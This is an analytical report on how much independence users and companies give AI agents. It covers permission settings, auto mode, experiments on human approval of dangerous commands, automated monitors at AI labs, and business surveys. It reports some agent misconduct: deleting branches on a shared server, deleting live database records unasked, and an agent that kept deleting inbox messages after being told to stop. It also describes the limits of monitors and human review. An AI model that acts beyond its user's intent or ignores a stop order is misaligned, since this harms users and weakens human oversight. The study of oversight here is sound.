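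Humans were also involved in fewer tool calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), than on simple ones, such as editing a line of code. The figures were 67% for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, although it can't measure experience on the API.

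The 0.8% is a share of actions, not jobs, so it is less reassuring than it looks. An agent might make 200 reversible edits to a website's code and then send one email to every customer. Only about 0.5% of its actions would be irreversible, but the job would still have a consequence nobody could undo. Anthropic's sampling also gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps.

Greater independence did not usually come with greater risk. On a classifier's scales from 1 to 10, agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. This suggests people give agents more freedom where less can go wrong. However, the classifier gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a risk score of only 2.2, which seems too low if the trades used real money. Anthropic could not tell whether they did, and it believes many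 of the riskiest actions in the sample were security tests. It considers the scores useful for comparing actions, but not as measurements of how dangerous each one is.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A client can't test a legal agent's contract by running it, as a programmer can with code, so there is little reason to assume that lawyers will come to delegate as programmers have. Data from outside the company do not yet make up for the lack of evidence from other fields. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also studies turn length and human supervision, but it too relies on records from Claude Code.

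The June 2026 edition of the company's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, allows a comparison between products. Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. This is close to discretion in the sense used in the first section. Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the translation, and building a website scores high because it leaves many choices to Claude.

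Claude had an average of 0.37 points more discretion in Claude Code than in ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model families, so Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people also choose the product, and someone who wants to work on a draft line by line will probably open a chat, while someone who wants ten finished posts may prefer Claude Code.

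According to older data from the Index, the share of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in 2025. Some accounts mistakenly attribute this figure to Claude Code. Anthropic found that by November 2025, people on Claude.ai were again collaborating with the model more often than they were handing it whole tasks.

### What do permission settings show?

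By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had removed at least some permission prompts. The main ways to handle the agent's proposed commands are as follows.

| Setting | What happens to the command |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user sees a prompt and approves or refuses. |
| Allow-rule | The command runs at once if it matches a rule that the user has set. |
| Bypass mode | The command runs without a permission prompt. |
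| Auto mode | An automated check lets the command run, or blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. |

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to deleting them.

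The 62% includes people who did either of these things once, perhaps months earlier. The 25% counts sessions, so a programmer who starts ten sessions a day affects it far more than one who starts ten a year. It also does not show a fall from the 40% in the February study, because that figure described only very experienced users.

Allow-rules show more clearly what people had permanently authorised. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created one for shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%. Another 43% allow, for example, any Python program, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. Some of these users may not have realised how much they were authorising, since a person tired of approving one harmless script could easily write a rule that covers every script.

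Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else. Large organisations and customers who reach Claude Code through the API or cloud providers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Many users of those apps are not programmers, but the safety data Anthropic published with the change apply only to Claude Code.

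Use of a default setting is weak evidence of what users want, because keeping it takes no effort. Before August, people who wanted fewer prompts had to change a setting, click an option or write a rule. Many did, which shows that they disliked the prompts or at least thought them not worth the time. Now that auto mode is the default, many will use it simply because they haven't changed the setting. The share who switch back to manual approval would be more informative, but Anthropic's October update doesn't give it.

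Users who dislike permission prompts may still want the agent's actions checked. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks to avoid constant prompts. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. Auto mode gives the agent less freedom if an engineer used to bypass every check, and it also sets aside the broadest allow-rules while it is on. But it gives the agent more freedom if the engineer used to approve each command. The spread of auto mode therefore doesn't show by itself whether users are granting agents more independence or less.

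Some users do not choose how much independence their agents have. Garner Health, a US health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If the log shows that an employee let an agent run for an hour without a prompt, that reflects her employer's decision as much as her own.

Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that the automated check catches more dangerous commands than people do, and that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours. It also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Auto mode may not have caused all of that difference, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch.

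### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic claims that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. If so, people may be holding agents back out of habit or caution. The claim is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

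METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, whereas Anthropic's is how long Claude ran. If an agent takes 30 minutes to write a program that would take a person five hours, METR would count a five-hour task and Anthropic a 30-minute turn. An agent could therefore reach the limit of its ability without running for more than an hour. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and says it does not try to reason across the two measures, but it still takes them together as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

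METR's measure uses a 50% success rate, and its tests have no real-world consequences. A programmer who must deliver working code might sensibly check the agent's progress every half hour, even on a five-hour task that it could sometimes finish alone. Short turns may also only reflect short jobs. Someone who asks Claude to rename a file gets a turn of a few seconds, which doesn't show how long she would let it run on a bigger task.

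Anthropic also notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. If better models were the only cause, jumps would be more likely. The smooth growth fits users learning to make fuller use of abilities the models already had. But it would also fit steady improvements to Claude Code, which Anthropic lists as a possible cause, or people adopting each new model gradually.

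The company's internal data have a similar weakness. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, but the data don't show that employees were intervening too much in August, since Claude may have needed the help then and improved by December.

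A more direct test would give agents the same real tasks with different amounts of human involvement and compare the results. If the results were just as good with less involvement, there would be an overhang for those tasks. People could still have good reasons not to give agents all the independence they could handle. Some of the workers in the previous section wanted to keep tasks because they enjoyed them, and that reason would remain even if an agent could do the tasks well.

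### What do AI laboratories delegate to their own agents?

People who build AI models should know better than most what agents can do, and they have early access to new ones. They delegate a lot of work to agents but mostly choose the problems themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares delegating work to Claude with an employee's career. A new engineer fixes a fault someone else has described. With experience, she receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and designs the approach herself. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. But an agent could write that much code at any of these stages, so the figure doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

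In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that classified its AI research and development on a scale designed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February.

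At AL4, a person still supplies the prompt and supervises, so Anthropic's description of this work as something Claude "leads" makes it sound more independent than it is. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so most of it was collaboration under close direction. None of it had reached AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so its accuracy also depends on how well those records show who did what.

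METR, an outside reviewer, found something similar when it worked with Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for their own work, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon become more important. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

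OpenAI describes a similar division of work in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model.

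The report also has data on the use of Codex and other coding agents that are the closest match to Anthropic's, but they cover only OpenAI's own research organisation. In mid-August, the organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the humans worked. The agents' total is high partly because researchers run several at once, and someone running four agents can't watch all of them closely. The report gives no figures on how often researchers approve actions or bypass permission checks. Codex has settings similar to Claude Code's, including an automated review mode and a full access mode.

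OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a human and found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is some evidence against a large deployment overhang, at least for difficult research, but it is not conclusive. A researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded anyway, and a sizeable minority of the successful tasks needed no intervention. OpenAI also used an automated classifier and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

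High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That fits the company's statement that people set the priorities, but measuring by text could understate how much planning the agents did, since deciding which experiment to run may take one sentence while the code for it may take a thousand lines.

OpenAI hopes to go further and have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human help and oversight. In Anthropic's comparison with a career, it would take on part of the job of the most senior staff. OpenAI says that people would supervise the system, but does not explain how closely. OpenAI also says that it does not yet know how to reach fully automated AI development safely.

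At Anthropic, much of the supervision is automated. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Mint reports that a second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. A human reviews about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week.

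## Does approving an agent's actions amount to supervising it?

Approving an agent's actions amounts to supervising it only if the person would refuse the bad ones. When people review coding commands one at a time, they seem to miss most of the dangerous ones. They probably do better when they can tell what an action will do.

In Anthropic's data from August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

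An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only those would approve 99%. The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users don't accept everything Claude proposes. Still, a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

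### Why do people approve so many prompts?

One likely reason is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code can ask a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often while she is busy with something else. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had already reported an approval rate of 93%.

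People may also approve actions out of habit or because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for her in future. An approval authorises one action, but it is weak evidence that the user wanted that action and weaker evidence that she wants the agent to stop asking.

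How much of the agent's work a person judges at once also matters. A permission prompt usually covers a single command, and many commands are hard to judge alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

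A plan describes the intended result in ordinary language. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). Claude searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. If Claude had first shown her a plan to "delete old branches from the shared server", she could have objected straight away, but she would be more likely to miss the problem in a line of code.

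Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may not follow it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan. They suggest that agents should also finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This works for document edits, which the user can still undo, but not for payments or emails, which have already gone out by the time she reviews them.

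### Would people catch a dangerous command?

To test whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

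Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in auto mode. In the version Anthropic described earlier, a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead the check to allow something dangerous.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The overlap between the commands the testers refused and those the check blocked shows how much a person adds to the check.

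| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

People refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have refused about 17 if they had caught these as often as they caught the rest. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands are hard for both people and the check to catch, in which case a second reviewer adds less than one might hope.

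Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since testers who approved everything quickly may have got through more. Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from that session can't explain most of the failures.

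If fatigue reduces attention, asking a person about more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per run, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who judges all 100 might catch only a tenth of the dangerous ones, or one every two runs. If a filter sent her only the 20 riskiest actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she caught half of those, she would stop two per run, even though the fifth never reached her.

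### How much weight can the experiment bear?

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on a practice project, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Programmers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully, although they might also be in more of a hurry. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

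In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so its good score apparently doesn't come from blocking almost everything.

The same article also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking Claude to tidy a proposed change, which doesn't clearly permit it to overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so manual approval does sometimes work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the check had a higher miss rate in an independent evaluation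 on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Anthropic claims that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts, not that it is safer than a careful expert. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

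These sessions involved real work, so the comparison avoids the experiment's main weakness. But users were not randomly assigned to the two settings. Programmers who work on live databases may prefer to approve each command, so manual sessions could offer more chances to do serious damage.

The comparison also includes only flagged sessions, which can make one setting look safer than the other when it isn't. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm under either setting, and that the safety systems flag all of those. If they flag 160 sessions in total with manual approval and 420 with auto mode, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions will be harmful, even though the two settings are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind of session, so the comparison is only weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

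### Do people do better with everyday tasks?

In an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), non-programmers caught far more. The 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

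Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach, but the rate varied by action. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Both actions were outside the task, but many travellers would welcome the call.

Yan's figure is much higher than Anthropic's 13.6%, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Yan also used only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The result is consistent with people judging better when they understand what an action does, but we can't tell whether the clear wording made the difference. Yan's participants had nothing at stake either.

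A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably stricter. That may be because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules but approved most of the overreach when asked, so they blocked only about 40% of it. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other groups. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection someone has.

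### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

If people are poor at checking an agent's actions, one response is to limit what agents can do on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They reviewed agent products and research, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. For example, an agent with broad access can combine individually safe steps in harmful ways, and one that can create any code might override the limits people set. They accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as how much help an agent can give, but they find no clear benefit from removing human control entirely, so they prefer semi-autonomous agents.

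Supporters of full autonomy reply that very capable systems could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people could develop such systems and still keep some control over them. This is reasonable unless human involvement would prevent the benefit, for instance because a person can't react fast enough.

The paper's definition is harder to defend because it can be read broadly or narrowly. Its scale of agents places any system that creates and executes new code at the highest level, which would seem to include coding agents that millions of people could already use. But its main definition also requires the agent to go beyond predefined constraints. An agent in auto mode writes and runs code, but an automated check can block it, so it doesn't clearly qualify. Depending on the reading, the paper opposes either a large class of existing products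 or something few companies say they want to sell.

The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions that could be catastrophic, but only where they are in a position to exercise control. The people who caught the error had independent information and good reason to doubt the alarm, while a programmer approving her sixtieth command of the afternoon usually has neither.

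### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people are losing the ability to exercise that control or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. Supervising an agent requires attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent has done so far, so people will get worse at it if using agents weakens all three.

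The paper also describes how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour outputs that are easy to approve over correct ones. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't show that it has happened to any deployed agent.

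One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. The paper's reply is that a search engine only returns information, while an agent's user is expected to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

A stronger objection is that the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from older kinds of automation, or from studies of people using chatbots to write essays. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so a break might have reversed it. Studies would have to follow the same people for months to show that supervising agents makes them worse at it.

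Many of the remedies would be useful either way. The paper suggests regular breaks, practice at doing the task without AI, and having the work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from it. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them, which is close to what Anthropic did to its testers. In a workplace this would be a form of surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could use the results to judge its staff.

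These measures would also use up some of the time that agents save. The paper cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI. A company that wants careful review may therefore have to lower its productivity targets, as the paper recommends.

### Is it enough to be able to step in?

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that people don't need to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Requiring approval for each step slows people down and may not improve safety. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have reached the same conclusion, since they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often.

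The later experiment supports the first half of this argument, that approvals catch little, but it doesn't show that people are better at stepping in. To stop an agent, a user has to notice the problem in time, and the agent has to obey. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

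Interrupting an agent, however quickly, can't undo an email or payment it has already sent, so a person still has to approve irreversible actions beforehand. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February data appeared irreversible, so asking about those alone would produce about one approval request for every 125 actions. But identifying them correctly is difficult, since a command that looks harmless may run a script that deletes a database.

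Some researchers and AI companies favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts under close supervision and gets more freedom as it proves reliable. How much approval it needs also depends on whether its actions are risky or hard to undo. For example, a company might review every refund a new agent proposes, then only refunds above £100, and eventually a random sample. This approach assumes that someone has measured the agent's past performance accurately and that it predicts future performance.

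Approval rates would be a poor measure of whether an agent can be trusted to act alone. An agent whose users approve 97% of its actions might seem trustworthy, even if most of those users would have approved a dangerous command too. Audits and tests of whether users catch planted errors would give better evidence.

Even an accurate record of an agent's actions is weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent with a 0.3% rate of serious errors would still have about a 5% chance of taking 1,000 actions without one (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A clean record of that length therefore can't confidently rule out three serious errors in the next 1,000 actions. The record is even weaker evidence if the company then replaces the underlying model or gives the agent a harder job, so the agent may have to earn back some of its autonomy.

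## Does spending on AI agents mean giving them authority?

Companies' heavy spending on AI agents mostly shows that they expect agents to do useful work. It is weaker evidence that they want agents to act independently, since many executives who plan to spend more on agents still want a person to approve what the agents do.

After a company pays for an agent, it has several more decisions to make before leaving the agent to work alone, and it can stop at any of them. For example, a wholesaler might buy an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers.

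| Decision | What the wholesaler does |
|---|---|
| Fund the project | Pays for a licence and sets a budget. |
| Deploy the agent | Puts it to work in the accounts department. |
| Give it access | Connects it to the suppliers' emails, the accounting system and the bank. |
| Let it act | Lets it match invoices to orders and correct the records without asking. |
| Let it commit the company | Lets it pay invoices and agree new payment terms. |
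| Stop reviewing it | No longer has anyone check what it paid or agreed. |

The decisions needn't come in this order. The wholesaler might connect the agent to its bank during a trial and then never use it for regular work, or let it pay invoices for years while an accountant checks every payment afterwards.

### What are companies paying for?

The largest sum is the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence about agents, because the same data centres and chips also run chatbots, search engines and advertising. Most of the four also rent computing power to other businesses. They are betting that these customers will want AI, but a customer can still approve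 every action its agents take.

In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June, 60% of respondents whose organisations use AI expected to invest more in it over the next year (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). But much of this money may not go to agents. Only about 20% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents across the business, compared with 47% for chatbots.

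Large companies have moved fastest. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% in 2025. The share at smaller organisations barely changed, at 22%. A company counts towards the 40% even if it is scaling agents in only one department, and no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function.

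McKinsey defines agents as systems capable of planning and executing several steps autonomously. Because this definition is based on capability, a company counts as using agents even if it approves every step. ExxonMobil's supervised data-repair system would qualify as an agent.

Press reports can further blur the difference between AI and agents. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports that McKinsey found nearly 45% of companies have scaled AI agents. The matching figure in the McKinsey report is 44%, but it covers AI of any kind.

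Some of the money never leads to a working agent. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey of IT and security leaders, 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. Cequence, which sells protection for agents, says many of these pilots left behind working credentials. An abandoned agent can therefore still have access to a company's systems after the company no longer wants it to act.

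The companies that do use agents often want to save money. In McKinsey's survey, 32% said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with coding agents. Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026), a poll of 750 technology leaders in the US and UK, found that 31% of firms were deploying agents specifically to reduce headcount. A company with that aim has some reason to want less supervision too, since supervisors are also staff. But it could also save money by having one person approve work that five people used to do.

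In two surveys, executives expected spending on agents to rise, but many still limited what agents could do on their own. Fortune (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review survey in which 86% of respondents expected investment in agents to increase over the next two years. Yet 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. In Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research*, 545 senior executives expected spending on agents to rise by 38% in a year. Nearly 80% of their organisations ran agents in supervised modes, with people keeping final approval over most actions. Only 22% were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy.

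These results contradict the inference that companies that spend on agents also give them authority, but they don't rule out companies loosening control later. Genpact's respondents expected to scale agents within 17 months on average, and some may plan to stop requiring approvals once the agents have proved reliable.

### Does access show what a company wants an agent to do?

In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, nearly three-quarters of organisations let agents modify code, the systems that test and release it, or the live systems that customers use, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). Only 37% enforce manual security reviews. But the first figure combines permissions with very different consequences. An agent that edits draft code can do much less damage than one that changes a working payment system.

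Agents also often have access that nobody meant them to use. In Cequence's survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited each agent to the access its task required. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of respondents said agents often received more access than necessary.

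One reason is that an agent is easiest to set up under an employee's account. If the wholesaler's agent logs in as the head of accounts, it can open the payroll files as well as the invoices, even though nobody decided it should. In the Palo Alto survey, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities.

Raghu Nandakumara, of the security company Illumio, offers another explanation in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. He thinks companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful one, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do. Illumio has a commercial interest in this view because it sells ways to contain such systems, but the explanation fits the gap Cequence found between what leaders believe and what they enforce.

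Sometimes the company has not made a decision. In the Palo Alto survey, 43% of organisations had in the past year found agents or automated workflows operating without security approval or oversight. An employee who sets up her own agent may well want it to act for her, but her employer has not agreed to that.

### Why do surveys of authority disagree?

Survey results on how much companies let AI do without approval range from 10% to 70%. The 10% figure comes from a survey of more than 1,300 executives by the IT services company TCS, as reported by the Russian trade publication Sostav. The 70% figure comes from Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers.

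Three other surveys fall in between. The security company Darktrace asked security professionals about AI in the teams that watch for attacks. EY (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders in July and August, separately from EY's consumer study. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports on a survey, associated with the consultancy Avanade, of 3,600 business decision-makers.

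| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TCS, in Sostav | Agents make decisions in several business functions without human sign-off. | 10% |
| Darktrace | AI can act independently in security operations, including some repairs. | 14% |
| EY | Agents sign and execute contracts. | 19% |
| EY | Agents initiate financial transactions. | 21% |
| EY | Agents make or approve material business decisions. | 41% |
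| Avanade, in Help Net Security | AI acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval. | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Illumio, in Help Net Security | AI makes decisions and takes actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. | 70% |

Much of the range comes from the wording of the questions. A company that has stopped requiring approval for password resets could answer yes to Illumio's question, because one small change is enough. To answer yes to TCS's, it would need agents that make decisions without sign-off in several parts of the business. The wholesaler could belong to both Illumio's 70% and TCS's 90% if its agent can correct invoice records without permission but needs permission for everything else.

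In Illumio's own results, agreement falls quickly when the question is specific. Only about three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

Avanade's figures cover much more than agents, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which usually follows steps fixed in advance. "Without routine review" could also describe a system that staff check now and then. The shares are very similar for such different technologies, which suggests that some managers answered from a general impression of AI instead of considering each type.

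EY's 41% is hard to interpret because an agent can "make" a decision that a person then has to confirm. For example, the agent may initiate a payment that a manager has to release. EY also asked whether organisations trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, and the answers work out to about a third overall who do. That is more than the 21% who let agents initiate transactions, so some leaders apparently express trust in agents that their organisations have not acted on.

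Survey results also depend on who answers. EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, nearly all of them large, so its figures would overstate the authority that companies in general give agents. Senior people may also overestimate how independently their systems act. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said AI had high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. But executives could also underestimate agents' authority, since they may not know about agents their staff have set up.

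In an earlier TCS (2026) study of more than 800 retail executives, 24% said they were using AI for autonomous decision-making. This doesn't necessarily conflict with TCS's 10% figure, because the retail question didn't require use across several business functions, and retailers have long used software to set prices and reorder stock.

Gravitee's headline figure, that a third of deployed agents have no human in the loop, is a share of agents, not companies. One company with thousands of small, unsupervised agents could raise it considerably even if most companies supervised all of theirs.

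Some sponsors, such as Gravitee, Illumio and Cequence, sell products for controlling agents, so they benefit if readers believe that agents have too much freedom. Gravitee even reports 2,445,553 fully autonomous agents, a figure far too precise to come from a poll of 750 people. Consultancies such as EY and Avanade benefit if readers feel they are falling behind. But the sponsors' interests can't explain most of the range. Darktrace also sells security products but reported 14%, and Illumio reported both the 70% and the three in ten.

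Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* reports that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Most of them want AI to propose workflows while people oversee the key decisions. A manager who requests a budget for "autonomous operations" may therefore want a system that asks for approval before it acts.

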